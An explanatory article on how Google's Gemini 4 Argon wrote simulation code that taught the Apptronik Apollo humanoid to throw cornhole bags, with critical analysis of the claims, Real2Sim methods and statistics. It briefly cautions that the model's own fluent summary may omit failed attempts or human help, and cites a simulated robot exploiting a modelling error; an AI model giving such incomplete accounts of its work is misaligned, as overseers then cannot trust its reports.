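# Gemini 4 Argon in robotics: how a general AI model taught a humanoid robot cornhole from a video

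## What is Gemini 4 Argon, and how can such a model direct a robot?

Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose AI model from Google. It takes in text, images, video and sound and produces text, including computer code. Google sells it mainly as a tool for programming and professional work, in competition with OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, have also used it to direct robots. In the best-known test, they gave it a video of a person playing cornhole, a lawn game in which players toss small bags at a hole in a board. Argon wrote code to teach the game to a humanoid robot called Apollo, which then sank seven throws in a row.

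Argon has no body and its output is text, so something has to turn that text into a robot's movements. Engineers can do this in more than one way.

### Release, access and price

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, nearly a year after Gemini 3, its previous flagship generation. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that at first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Mills also cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

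Google made Argon generally available on 13 October and published its examples of the model at work on robots the same day. Developers and companies reach the model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests and receive answers. This is the form of access that matters for robotics, because a program on a robot's computer can send the model a camera picture and carry out the command it gets back. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans got Argon in the Gemini chat app and in the AI Mode of Google Search, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Ultra subscribers also got it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Two days later, Schoon (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* that Pro subscribers were getting it there too.

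API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word; pictures and video count as tokens too. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* listed Argon's standard rate as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through 30 November 2026, and $4 and $20 from 1 December. The output rate also covers the reasoning text the model produces before it answers. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the model has no free tier.

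A single robot chore can take many requests, each with a new picture. Suppose a request carries 5,000 tokens of images and instructions, and Argon produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. At the December rate that costs four cents, so a chore with twenty such requests costs 80 cents. Google charges half as much for work that can wait, such as labelling old robot videos, but a robot in the middle of a chore needs its answers right away.

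The cornhole result came from Argon, which is no longer the strongest model in its family. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which it built on Argon, on 29 October.

### Three ways to direct a robot

At the lowest level, a program controls a robot by telling each motor how far or how hard to turn, often hundreds of times a second. Roboticists call the rule that chooses these commands a policy. It maps what the robot senses to what it does next, usually written a = π(o), where o is the observation (the current camera images and joint positions), a is the action, and π is the policy. A policy can be one line of code ("if the finger sensors detect contact, stop closing") or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. When an AI model directs a robot, the practical question is where the policy comes from.

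Take a small household job. An empty soda can stands on a table and should end up in the bin.

One option is to use the model as the policy. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the can in the bin", and directly outputs motor commands, such as moving the hand forward two centimetres, turning the wrist slightly to the left and closing the fingers. It then takes in new images and outputs the next few commands. The model learned to grasp from recordings, without anyone writing a routine for it. Most of these recordings were made by people steering robots through chores by remote control, so each one pairs the camera images with the robot's motor movements.

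A VLA can handle things that are hard to specify in code, such as how a thin can gives under the fingers, but it has to learn them from recordings. Apptronik, the company that makes Apollo, has a facility of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin, Texas, where robots repeat warehouse, factory and shop tasks to produce these recordings, according to Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot, opens Robot Park* (2026). The data goes into Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's specialised family of robot models. Training a VLA on ten thousand examples of cans being picked up and set down would not necessarily make it good at throwing one.

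Argon's text-only output does not quite rule this option out, because Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, wrote its motor commands as strings of number tokens. But a large model that reasons before it answers is slow compared with the rate at which motors need commands. In the physical robot examples in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Argon works through commands and code instead.

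Commands are the simpler case. Engineers first write a small library of commands, called motion primitives, such as "look at this spot", "grasp at this point" and "place there". The planner is an AI model, in this case a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and answers in text. It works out from the camera picture that a can is 35 centimetres in front of the robot and 13 centimetres to the left, then writes a grasp command with those coordinates. Conventional robot software turns the coordinates into joint angles, finds a path that avoids the table, and runs the motors. The planner then gets a new picture and, if the can has slipped, writes another grasp command.

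Rao shows Argon running a simple robot arm in this way to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. The advantage is that nobody has to collect recordings of mugs and napkins. Speed also matters less, because the arm's own software controls the motion between requests.

The robot can do only what its commands, alone or combined, allow. If the bin is across the room, the robot has to throw the can, but it can't build a throw from commands like "grasp" and "place". Nor can the planner improvise one by sending instructions mid-swing, because a hand moving at five metres a second travels five centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so even a slightly late instruction is useless.

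For a job like that, the AI model can write code that programs or trains a separate controller. It might write a throwing routine with a few adjustable numbers, such as the swing speed, wrist angle and moment of release. It then writes a simulation of the arm, the can and the bin, runs the throw many times, and keeps the numbers that land the can in the bin. Or it might write a training program that has a neural network learn the throw by trial and error. Either way, the finished controller runs on the robot at full speed, and the large model isn't involved during the throw. Afterwards, the model can use a picture of where the can landed to correct the numbers. The cornhole test used this approach.

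These approaches are easy to combine. In another of Rao's examples, Spot, a four-legged robot from the American firm Boston Dynamics with an arm on its back, had to put soda cans in a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Argon was prompted to use an existing skill to pick up the cans. For the pedal, Argon built a simulated copy of the bin and practised balancing on three legs while pressing with the fourth, before Spot tried the real one.

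Each approach requires the developer to supply something different. A VLA needs recordings from robots, preferably from the same kind of robot. A planner needs well-written commands, and the engineering approach needs a sufficiently accurate simulation. General models get better at reading pictures and writing code independently of any work on robots, which is the main reason to expect a model like Argon to be useful here.

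### Simulation, transfer and "zero-shot"

A physics simulation is a program that computes how objects would move. It starts from the position, speed and mass of every object, works out the forces, calculates where everything will be a tiny moment later, and then repeats the process from there. MuJoCo, the simulator in the Spot example, is free, open-source software that Google DeepMind maintains. Its standard step is two thousandths of a second, so simulating one second of a can's flight takes 500 steps. A computer can run these steps far faster than real time, and no one has to collect the cans after a missed throw.

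Practice of this kind helps little unless the simulated table and bin resemble the real ones. Real2Sim, short for "real to simulation", means building a simulation of a particular scene from records of it. Rao lists a robot's camera feeds, video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, and even sketches on paper among the records Argon can use. The simulation needs accurate shapes, but it also needs weights and friction, which no single photograph shows.

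Running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and such projects often fail at this step. A real motor may respond slightly late, or a real can may be dented, and a policy tuned to the simulation then misses. Roboticists call these differences the reality gap.

A model does a task "zero-shot" if it had no training examples of that task beforehand. It may still have relevant knowledge, since any model trained on a large part of the internet will have had many mugs in its training data. The term also doesn't, by itself, rule out practice once the task has begun. Rao uses it for the arm with the mug and lists Spot's rehearsed pedal step separately. It fits the cornhole test poorly, since Argon had a video of the game to work from and practised before the robot threw.

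### Apollo and Apptronik

Apollo is a humanoid robot with a head, a torso, two arms and two hands. Its maker, Apptronik, grew out of a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. The company showed the first Apollo in 2023. It was 5 feet 8 inches (173 centimetres) tall and weighed 160 pounds (73 kilograms), and Apptronik rated it to lift 55 pounds.

Apptronik unveiled the current version, Apollo 2, in July 2026, though it says the robot had already been at work for more than a year. Apollo 2 comes in two forms, one on legs and one on a wheeled base. The company says it designed the wheeled form to meet existing safety standards for industrial mobile robots, and the legged form for more complicated surroundings. The difference matters for throwing because a robot on two legs has to keep its balance while its arm swings, whereas a wheeled base mostly stays in place.

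The robot in the cornhole test was an Apollo 2, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*. 何 also mentions the cameras in the robot's eyes, the most important sensors in the test, which Argon used to measure the board's position.

Apptronik and Google DeepMind have a research partnership in which data from Apollo 2 robots helps train the Gemini Robotics models. Apptronik describes Apollo 2 as a platform for collecting data and training models, with a later version, Apollo 3, meant for commercial sale. Robotics 24/7 reports that Apollo 2 robots gather data in Austin, at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO, and at Google DeepMind. The researchers who tried Argon on Apollo were therefore working with a robot their laboratory knew well, which probably saved them a good deal of preparation. A team with an unfamiliar robot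 might take longer to get as far.

### Cornhole

Cornhole is a popular game in the United States, played in back gardens, car parks and professional leagues. Two boards, each two feet wide and four feet long, face each other with 27 feet (8.2 metres) between their front edges under regulation rules. Each board slopes toward the thrower at roughly ten degrees, with its front edge a few inches off the ground and its back edge a foot off the ground. Near the top of each board is a round hole six inches (15 centimetres) across. Players throw cloth bags that are about six inches square, weigh roughly a pound, and are filled with dried corn or plastic pellets. A bag in the hole scores three points, and a bag that stays on the board scores one.

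Most good throws land on the board and slide up into the hole, so a bag that lands a foot short can still go in. An "airmail" drops straight through the hole without touching the board, which leaves almost no margin for error. A bag descending at a shallower angle also has a smaller opening to pass through. Seen along the bag's path, the hole is only about 4.2 inches from front to back at 35 degrees, compared with 5.2 inches at 50 degrees, so airmail throws tend to go high.

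Cornhole is convenient for a robot in some ways, because the board does not move, the thrower makes one motion at a time, and anyone can see whether the bag went in. But the bag is harder to simulate than a ball because it is soft and its filling shifts in flight.

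## What happened in the cornhole test?

Google DeepMind posted the result on 13 October 2026, and Norman Di Palo, a robotics researcher at the company, posted his own account.

The details of how Apollo got from the video to its seven successful throws come mostly from 何, who calls the method "video-to-sim-to-real" in a report of 26 October. A week earlier, Antipov (2026) described the same test in *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку* for the Russian site SecurityLab and pointed out several things Google had left out.

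### From the video to a simulated throw

The input was a single clip of a person throwing bags, according to Antipov. 何 reports that Argon tracked the person's arm swing and throw, then mapped these movements onto Apollo's joints and hand. The mapping is necessary because a robot's arm has different proportions and limits from a person's. If Apollo's arm is longer, for example, swinging it at the same turning speed moves the hand faster, and the bag flies too far.

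Antipov puts less emphasis on imitation, saying that the robot doesn't have to copy the person mechanically and that the system has to find movements that suit the robot's own joints and motors. The two descriptions are compatible if Argon used the person's throw as a first guess and later changed it.

Apollo's board also might not have been in the same place as the board in the video, so Argon had to find out where to aim. It used the cameras in the robot's eyes to measure the board's position in three dimensions, according to 何. If the measurement puts the board 10 centimetres too far away, a throw that is perfect in simulation lands 10 centimetres long in the room, which can be enough to miss the hole.

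Robots could already aim and throw at a cornhole board. NVIDIA features a cornhole project that uses Susan, an industrial robot arm with a webcam. A small computer on the arm detects the ring around the hole, estimates its position and calculates the throw. But people wrote Susan's program for that one job, whereas Argon itself wrote the code for Apollo's practice.

That code was a physics simulation of the robot's body and the board. Antipov and 何 don't name the simulator or say whether Argon was given a ready-made model of Apollo. A ready-made model would have saved a lot of work, because a simulated humanoid needs a mass, a range of movement and a motor strength for every joint. The board is much simpler to model, since it is little more than a sloping box with a hole. Google DeepMind may well have had a model of Apollo from its earlier work with the robot.

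Argon then practised in the simulation. 何 says it adjusted the robot's posture and swing until the arm moved through a smooth arc. Antipov notes that misses in simulation don't wear out or damage an expensive robot.

### The real throws

After practice in simulation, the robot still needed what Di Palo's post calls "a few real shots to improve". According to 何, Argon observed the result of each throw and, between throws, moved the release point (the place in the swing where the hand lets go of the bag) by a few centimetres.

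Moving the release point by a few centimetres changes the timing of a fast swing by only about a hundredth of a second. But it also changes the angle at which the bag leaves the hand, which can move the landing point by tens of centimetres over a regulation distance. The size of the correction therefore doesn't show how badly the first throws missed.

After the corrections, Apollo put seven bags in a row into the hole. At three points each, that makes 21, enough to win a game of cornhole if the opponent scores nothing.

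Apollo also gave a spoken account of how it had learned the game, with gestures. 何 credits Argon with a summary in four steps, which probably comes from this talk:

1. Watch the video and track the movement.
2. Measure positions in three dimensions and build a physics simulation.
3. Practise in the simulation and adjust the posture.
4. Adjust the release point on the real robot.

The summary may well be accurate, since Argon wrote the code and could have had access to the record of its work. But language models can give fluent accounts that omit failed attempts or help from people, and this summary mentions neither. 何's description closely follows the same four steps, so it may be based partly on what the model produced. That makes it weaker evidence than a session log or the code itself would be.

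### Where the accounts differ

In its post, Google DeepMind describes Apollo as learning the game "just by watching a video". Di Palo makes a more modest claim by mentioning a "few real shots". Google DeepMind's phrase reasonably describes where the skill came from, because the accounts mention no recordings of a robot playing cornhole, but it misleadingly leaves out the practice in simulation and the corrections on the real robot.

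The difference affects how impressive the simulation was. If Apollo had sunk its first seven real throws, the simulation would have had to match the real arm, bag and board very closely. With corrections allowed, it only had to get the throw close enough for a few adjustments to fix the rest. That is still useful, because a robot that starts close to the target needs far fewer real throws than one that starts from scratch.

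The accounts also differ on speed. 何 reports that the method lets robots learn complex skills in hours, while building a simulation by hand traditionally takes weeks. Antipov writes that Google has published no data comparing the cost and speed of this training with conventional methods. It is unclear whether the hours cover the whole job, from receiving the video to the seventh bag, or leave out the time people spent connecting Argon to the robot and preparing the room.

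The comparison with weeks also seems generous to Argon for this task. An engineer who already had a working simulation of Apollo could probably add a cornhole board in a day, although simulating the soft bag and the moment of release accurately might take much longer. A team starting without a model of the robot would more plausibly need weeks. Argon's advantage would be clearer if Google had timed an experienced engineer on the same task with the same tools.

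Antipov calls the robot Apollo and 何 calls it Apollo 2. The two names probably refer to the same robot, since Apptronik's product page, *Meet Apollo 2*, also uses plain "Apollo" for the new machine. Neither news report says whether the robot in the test had legs or a wheeled base.

### In what sense was it zero-shot?

Nobody appears to have steered Apollo through cornhole throws by remote control to produce training data, so the result was zero-shot in the sense that the robot had no prior examples of the task. But Argon did have one example, the video of the person. Robotics researchers usually call learning from a single demonstration "one-shot imitation", which describes the test better.

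The term also has a narrower meaning in simulation work, where "zero-shot transfer" means that a controller trained in simulation works on the real robot without further adjustment. The cornhole test as a whole doesn't qualify, because Argon moved the release point between real throws. Only Apollo's first real throw could have been a test of zero-shot transfer, and neither 何 nor Antipov reports where that bag landed.

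Google uses "zero-shot" more loosely. In Rao's zero-shot mug example, the arm could try again if a grasp failed, so a task can involve correction along the way and still count as zero-shot. However, that arm had no demonstration or simulated practice to draw on.

In *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025) had already used ordinary single-camera videos of people to train a humanoid in simulation, and it learned to climb stairs and sit down. They designed their system, VideoMimic, specifically to convert videos into robot skills, whereas Argon, a general AI model, wrote the simulation for this task as it would write any other program.

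Antipov considers this automation the main novelty. Engineers have long trained robots in simulation, but they had to model the objects, set the physical quantities and write much of the control code themselves. Antipov adds that the single video did not replace Argon's earlier training or the software that runs the robot.

### What Google has not published

Antipov notes that Google released neither full statistics on the attempts before the streak nor results under changed conditions. Several other details that would help in judging the test are also missing:

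- The total number of throws. Di Palo's "few" suggests a short session, but it isn't a count, and it doesn't say whether the team had held earlier sessions.
- The misses before the streak, and how far each bag landed from the hole. These would show how good the simulated throw was and how much each correction improved it.
- The throwing distance. At the regulation 8.2 metres, a sideways error of one degree puts the bag about 14 centimetres off centre. At four metres the same error is only seven centimetres, and the bag may still drop in.
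- The computing time, including the number of simulated throws. The researchers also haven't said whether the finished controller was a neural network or a throwing routine with a few adjustable numbers.
- The help that people gave. Someone had to write Argon's instructions and give it access to the robot, and may also have fixed its code or put each bag in Apollo's hand.
- Any trials with the board in a new position.

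The prompts Rao published for other tests show how much people can contribute before a robot moves. The prompt for Spot's pedal bin included instructions for Argon to check in the front cameras that the robot's foot was centred on the pedal. It also called for two additional AI agents, one to verify the foot's position and one to verify that the hand was over the bin. The mug prompt included ready-made commands and a recommended order for using them. If the cornhole prompt contained similar advice about throwing, Argon had less to work out for itself.

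At October's prices, running Argon was probably a minor expense. 何 reports a 95% discount on cached input, material the model has already processed. This lowers the cost of a long session, in which researchers can send the model the same video and code many times. The robot and the researchers' time were almost certainly more expensive, but Google has given no figures for either.

Moving the board would have been the most informative addition to the test. A robot can hit a stationary target every time by repeating one exact movement, without any general ability to throw. If someone moves the board half a metre, the robot has to measure the new position and throw differently. Argon's method could handle this in principle, since it starts by measuring where the board is. A trial would show whether Argon could adapt the throw at once or needed another round of practice and correction.

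### What seven in a row supports

If Apollo's throws are independent and each has the same probability p of going in, the probability that seven particular throws all go in is p⁷. For a robot that makes 65% of its throws, this is 0.65⁷, or about 0.05.

If the researchers had decided beforehand to count those seven throws, the result would be good evidence that the robot's true success rate was above 65%, because a robot with a lower rate would make all seven less than 5% of the time. The result would not show that the rate was as high as 90% or 95%, because a robot with a 70% success rate still has an 8% chance of making all seven.

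The evidence is weaker if the researchers picked the streak from a longer session, since even a mediocre thrower eventually has a good run. The average number of throws needed for such a run can be calculated one success at a time. Let A be the average for a run of a certain length, and let p be the chance that a throw succeeds. To extend the run by one, the robot needs those A throws and then one more, and if the extra throw misses, it has to start again. The average for the longer run is therefore (A + 1)/p.

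A robot that sinks half its throws needs an average of 2 throws to sink one, 6 to sink two in a row, 14 for three, 30 for four, 62 for five, 126 for six and 254 for seven. A robot that sinks 80% needs only about 19 throws on average to sink seven in a row.

| True success rate | Chance of sinking seven throws chosen in advance | Average throws needed for seven in a row | Chance of seven in a row somewhere in 50 throws |
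|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 254 | 17% |
| 65% | 5% | 55 | 59% |
| 80% | 21% | 19 | 96% |
| 90% | 48% | 11 | over 99% |

In a session of 50 throws, a robot with a 65% success rate would more likely than not make seven in a row. Di Palo's description suggests a shorter session. If Apollo threw eight bags while Argon was making corrections and then seven more, it made 15 throws. A 50% thrower would have a run of seven in those 15 only about 4% of the time, and a 65% thrower about 18%. On these assumptions, a robot that usually missed would be unlikely to make seven in a row by chance alone. This calculation doesn't hold if the team ran many such sessions and posted the best one.

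The assumption of a constant success rate is also doubtful, because the corrections were meant to raise it. Misses early in the session therefore don't count against the final throw. It would be more useful to know how many bags Apollo threw after the last correction, and whether the streak ended because the robot missed or because the researchers stopped.

The throws are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a well-tuned throw tends to land in nearly the same spot each time if the board and the robot stay in the same places. So the streak is mainly evidence that Apollo could repeat one good throw under one set of conditions. Even under those conditions, Apollo would have to sink 29 bags in a row, with the number fixed before the first throw, to support a success rate above 90% by the same 5% standard.

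## How does a video become a simulation?

Turning a video into a simulation means converting a series of flat pictures into a list of solid objects, with positions in metres, weights in kilograms, and joints that turn about known axes. Google has not published the code that Argon wrote for cornhole, so its exact method is unknown. But any Real2Sim method has to produce this information, and roboticists were already doing so before Argon, by hand or with chains of specialised programs.

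### Camera position and scale

The program first has to work out where the camera was and how distances in the scene correspond to pixels. In the simplest model of a camera, an object W metres wide and Z metres away appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and a cornhole board 0.6 metres wide appears 150 pixels wide, the board is 1,000 × 0.6 / 150 = 4 metres away.

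This only works if the program has the real size of something in the scene, such as the board's width. A toy board half as wide and half as far away would look the same. Moving the camera doesn't solve the problem, because a miniature room filmed with proportionally smaller camera movements would produce the same video. Cornhole is convenient because regulation boards all have the same dimensions, which probably appear many times in the internet text a model is trained on.

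The flying bag offers a second check. Any object in free flight accelerates downward at about 9.8 metres per second squared, so if the reconstructed bag accelerates at 10.8, the reconstruction is about 10% too large. (This assumes that nobody has slowed down or sped up the clip.)

Focal length is a bigger source of error than pixel measurements. If the program's measurement of the board's width is off by one pixel, its estimate of the distance changes by about 3 centimetres. A 5% error in the focal length changes it by 20 centimetres. Internet clips often don't include the focal length, so the program has to estimate it from the picture, for example from how quickly parallel edges converge. In the cornhole test, such an error would not necessarily have spoiled the robot's aim, because Argon measured the board again with Apollo's own cameras, but it could still have distorted the estimated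 speed of the person's swing.

### The person, the board and the bag

A rigid object's pose consists of three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. Each corner of a cornhole board has a horizontal and a vertical position in the picture, so the four corners provide eight measurements, which is enough for standard software to calculate these six numbers in a fraction of a second. The bag is small, soft and often blurred, but for a throw the program mainly needs the path of its centre.

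People are harder to reconstruct. Pose-estimation software marks joints such as the shoulder, elbow and wrist in each frame, then searches for a three-dimensional skeleton that would produce the same picture. Depth is often ambiguous. For example, a forearm pointing 30 degrees toward the camera looks almost the same length as one pointing 30 degrees away. The software usually handles this by favoring common poses and smooth movement between frames.

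The moment of release is especially hard to determine from video. At 30 frames per second, a hand moving at 6 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between frames, so the fingers may well open between two of them. The program can estimate the release better by fitting a curve to the bag's flight and tracing it back to the hand, but this doesn't show how the fingers let go. Argon later moved Apollo's release point by a few centimetres between real throws. An ordinary clip could easily produce an error of that size, but so could differences between the simulated arm and the real one.

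### Writing the simulator file

Next, the program needs a shape for each object. Reconstruction software often produces a mesh, a surface made of thousands of small triangles. A mesh can look convincing but be unsuitable for physics, because MuJoCo normally replaces it with its convex hull when calculating collisions. The convex hull is the shape cling film would make if stretched tightly around the object. For a cornhole board, this shape covers the hole, so no bag could go in.

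The usual solution is to build the board from simple blocks with a gap between them. Here is an invented example in MuJoCo's format, with lengths in metres and angles in degrees:

```xml
<mujoco>
  <option timestep="0.002" gravity="0 0 -9.81"/>
  <worldbody>
    <geom type="plane" size="10 10 0.1"/>
    <body name="board" pos="4.6 0 0.2" euler="0 -10 0">
      <geom type="box" pos="-0.15 0 0" size="0.45 0.3 0.006" friction="0.4"/>
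      <geom type="box" pos="0.525 0 0" size="0.075 0.3 0.006" friction="0.4"/>
      <geom type="box" pos="0.375 0.1875 0" size="0.075 0.1125 0.006" friction="0.4"/>
      <geom type="box" pos="0.375 -0.1875 0" size="0.075 0.1125 0.006" friction="0.4"/>
    </body>
    <body name="bag" pos="0.3 0 1">
      <freejoint/>
      <geom type="box" size="0.05 0.05 0.025" mass="0.45" friction="0.4"/>
    </body>
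  </worldbody>
</mujoco>
```

The first and last lines open and close the file. The `option` line sets the time step to 0.002 seconds and makes gravity pull downward. `worldbody` contains everything in the scene, starting with a flat floor.

The `body` line for the board puts its centre 4.6 metres in front of the robot and 20 centimetres above the floor, and tilts it by 10 degrees so that the far end is higher. The board has no joint, so it can't move. Its first `geom` is the large block in front of the hole, the second is the strip behind it, and the other two are the pieces to the left and right. The hole between the four blocks is 15 centimetres square. MuJoCo measures a box from its centre to its sides, so a board 0.6 metres wide has a size of 0.3.

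The bag starts one metre above the floor. `freejoint` lets it move and turn in any direction, and the next line sets its shape, mass (450 grams) and friction. A complete file would also need a model of Apollo.

This file contains two compromises. First, the simulated bag is a rigid block only 10 centimetres wide. A real bag is about as wide as the hole and goes in by folding, but a rigid block of that width could get stuck on top. MuJoCo can also simulate soft objects, though more slowly. Second, the hole is square, which gives it about 27% more area than a round hole 15 centimetres across, so some bags that would hit the rim of the real hole would go in. Small blocks across the corners would fix most of this.

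When two objects touch, MuJoCo by default uses the higher of their two friction values. If the programmer sets the board's friction to 0.4 but forgets to set the bag's, the bag gets the standard value of 1 and stops on the board much too soon.

An object with moving parts also needs joints. For the pedal bin in the Spot test, the model had to include a moving pedal and lid. A hinge takes one line of code, but that line has to specify the hinge's axis, position and range of motion, and a photograph of a closed bin shows little of this.

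Small mistakes in a simulation matter because a robot practising by trial and error will use any movement that earns a good score. The Tech (2024), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a robot that was supposed to learn to open a microwave in simulation. The hinge was slightly out of place, and the robot jammed itself into the bottom of the microwave to exploit the error.

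### Mass, friction and grip

The shape of the board is much easier to recover from a video than the way it behaves when something touches it. The bag's mass is also hard to recover. It has almost no visible effect on the bag's flight, because light and heavy objects fall at the same rate if air resistance is small. It doesn't noticeably change the slide up the board either, since a bag twice as heavy has twice the friction force and twice the inertia, so it slows at the same rate.

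Mass still matters to the robot, because a heavier bag makes the arm harder to swing. An AI model can recognise a cornhole bag and assume it has the regulation weight of about a pound. That is a good guess for cornhole, but this method would work poorly for an opaque bottle, which looks the same full or empty.

Friction does leave some evidence in the video. A bag sliding up a board tilted at angle θ slows down at a rate of g(sin θ + μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, which the file sets to 0.4. If the bag starts sliding at 2 metres per second up a board tilted at 10 degrees and stops after 36 centimetres, the equation gives a μ of 0.40. If the program overestimates the starting speed by 10%, it gets 0.52. A blurred video can easily cause an error that large, and the equation also leaves out how a real bag flops and spins when it lands.

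Grip is harder still, because the fingers hide most of the contact between the hand and the bag.

| Quantity | Evidence in an ordinary video | Likely quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and tilt of the board | Edges and corners | Good, once the scale is known |
| Path of the bag | Its position in each frame | Good |
| Movement of the person's arm | Position of each joint in the picture | Fair, with uncertain depth |
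| Moment of release | One or two frames, often blurred | Fair to poor |
| Friction of the board | How far the bag slides | Poor |
| Mass of the bag | Almost none during the flight | A guess based on the type of object |
| Grip | The hand hides most of it | Poor |

Rao describes the simulated copies that Argon builds as "physically calibrated". Geometry can be calibrated from images alone, but calibrating mass and friction normally requires system identification, which means comparing simulated motion with measurements of the real object or robot.

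### From a human arm to a robot arm

Motion retargeting converts a person's movement into a robot's movement. The simplest method copies the joint angles, so when the person's elbow bends by 40 degrees, the robot's does too. But if the robot's arm is longer, the same joint motion moves its hand faster. The length of a throw grows roughly with the square of the hand's speed, so an arm that is 10% longer sends the bag about 21% farther, which is about 1.7 metres too far at regulation distance.

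Another method copies the path of the hand. Let p(t) be the position of the person's hand at time t, measured from the shoulder. A program searches for robot joint angles q(t) that make

Σₜ ‖h(q(t)) − s·p(t)‖²

as small as possible. Here h(q) is where the robot's hand ends up when its joints have the angles q, and s adjusts for the difference in arm length. The sum adds up the squared distances between the robot's hand and the scaled human path. The program also has to keep every joint within its range and every motor within its limits on speed and force.

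Those limits can rule out the person's technique. To hit a target four metres away and 75 centimetres below the hand, a bag has to leave the hand at about 5.7 metres per second or more. If the arm measures 70 centimetres from shoulder to palm and turns only at the shoulder, it has to swing at about 470 degrees per second to throw that fast. If the shoulder motor can reach only 300, the robot needs extra speed from its elbow, wrist or waist. If the motor is fast enough but too weak to reach that speed in time, a longer backswing may help.

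The timing of the fingers also needs adjusting. If the robot's fingers take 50 milliseconds longer to open than the person's, the hand travels nearly 30 centimetres during that delay, so the robot has to start opening them earlier.

Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-SIM* that mapping human motion onto robots often fails when the two bodies differ greatly. Their system builds a realistic simulation from a video of a person, tracks the object's motion, and trains a simulated robot to reproduce it. In cornhole, the robot would get a reward for sending the bag along a similar arc, regardless of how it moved its arm. Their videos also record the distance to each point in the picture, which removes the problem of scale.

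Argon may have combined the two methods, first copying the person's swing, as 何 describes, then adjusting it to improve the bag's flight. Starting from a roughly correct swing makes practice much faster, since most random arm movements would send the bag nowhere near the board.

### Robot cameras, first-person video and sketches

Google's three listed inputs for Real2Sim suit different jobs.

A robot's own cameras are the easiest source to use. Engineers can measure their focal lengths in advance, and the robot can calculate where each camera is from its joint angles. One command in Rao's mug prompt takes a point in the camera picture and the height of a surface, and returns that point's position on the surface. The robot can also look again from another angle or push an object to see how it moves. But the robot has to be in the room already.

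First-person video, usually from a camera on someone's head or glasses, gives a close view of the hands, which is useful for tasks such as folding a towel or unscrewing a lid. The program has to separate the movement of the head from the movement of the objects, but the changing viewpoint also shows the objects from more sides. First-person video would be less suitable for cornhole because the thrower's shoulder and much of the backswing are out of view. Argon's clip showed enough of the arm for it to track the swing, so someone other than the thrower probably filmed it.

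A sketch is a quick way to specify which parts an object has and how they move, though its perspective is usually wrong and it contains no measurements unless someone writes them in. An engineer could draw a box with a lid, mark the hinge and write "30 cm" along one side, and the model would choose the remaining dimensions. The sketch can include things that a camera can't see, such as the weight of the box. A sketch could also be used to produce a training scene for a workstation that doesn't exist yet.

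### Training from one photo of a desk

Google also tested whether a simulation that Argon built from a single photo could improve a real robot. Antipov reports that Argon turned a picture of a desk into a three-dimensional simulation for robot arms. It then devised 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 training episodes, each a simulated attempt at one task.

After training with this data, the real robot's success rate rose from 56% to 75% in Google's internal tests, and the average time per task fell from 35 to 24 seconds.

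This is in some ways stronger evidence for automatic Real2Sim than the cornhole streak, because it compares a robot's performance before and after the training. A photo doesn't show motion or the backs of objects, so Argon had to guess a lot. If the gain is real, those guesses were good enough to be useful.

Antipov's report doesn't identify the robot or give the number of real attempts Google counted. Nine successes in 16 attempts is 56%, and 12 in 16 is 75%, so the published percentages could come from a difference of only three successes, which chance alone could easily produce. With 50 attempts before and 50 after, the improvement would be about twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. Several hundred attempts would be enough to settle whether the improvement was real.

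The baseline is also unclear. The robot already succeeded 56% of the time, so it presumably had a working policy that the simulated episodes trained further. But it isn't clear whether Google tested it on the desk in the photo or a different one, or whether the real tasks were among the 77. Success on a new desk would be more impressive. It would also help to know how much the same policy would have improved with the same amount of practice in a simulation built by an engineer.

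The average time may have fallen mostly because the robot failed less often, rather than because it moved faster. If each failed attempt ran to a 60-second limit, an overall average of 35 seconds with 44% failures would mean that successful attempts took about 15 seconds. If successful attempts still took 15 seconds after training, the drop in failures alone would reduce the average to about 27 seconds, most of the way to 24. But if Google timed only successful attempts, the robot did become faster.

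### What earlier systems left to engineers

*Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) introduced RialTo, a system that shows how much manual work Real2Sim required two years before Argon. The Robot Report explains that the user scanned a room with a phone app such as Polycam. The user then cut the scan into separate objects in RialTo's editing program and specified the joints by hand. An expert also had to provide about 15 demonstrations on the real robot. The system then practised in simulation, and The Tech reports a 67% improvement in robustness over a robot that only imitated demonstrations.

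Researchers automated more of these steps in 2025, usually by connecting several AI models. A vision-language model might find and label the objects in a picture, a second model might turn each object into a 3D shape, and a third might fill in the background behind the objects. Another program would then place the shapes in the scene. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) converts real videos into simulated scenes to test robot policies, because tests on physical robots are slow, sometimes unsafe, and hard to repeat exactly.

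*Real2Render2Real* (2025) produces robot training data without simulating forces, so it avoids some of the hardest estimates, such as the mass or friction of a mug. This works when the object mostly moves with the hand. Simulating a throw requires at least the physics of flight, and simulating a bag sliding into the hole also requires friction.

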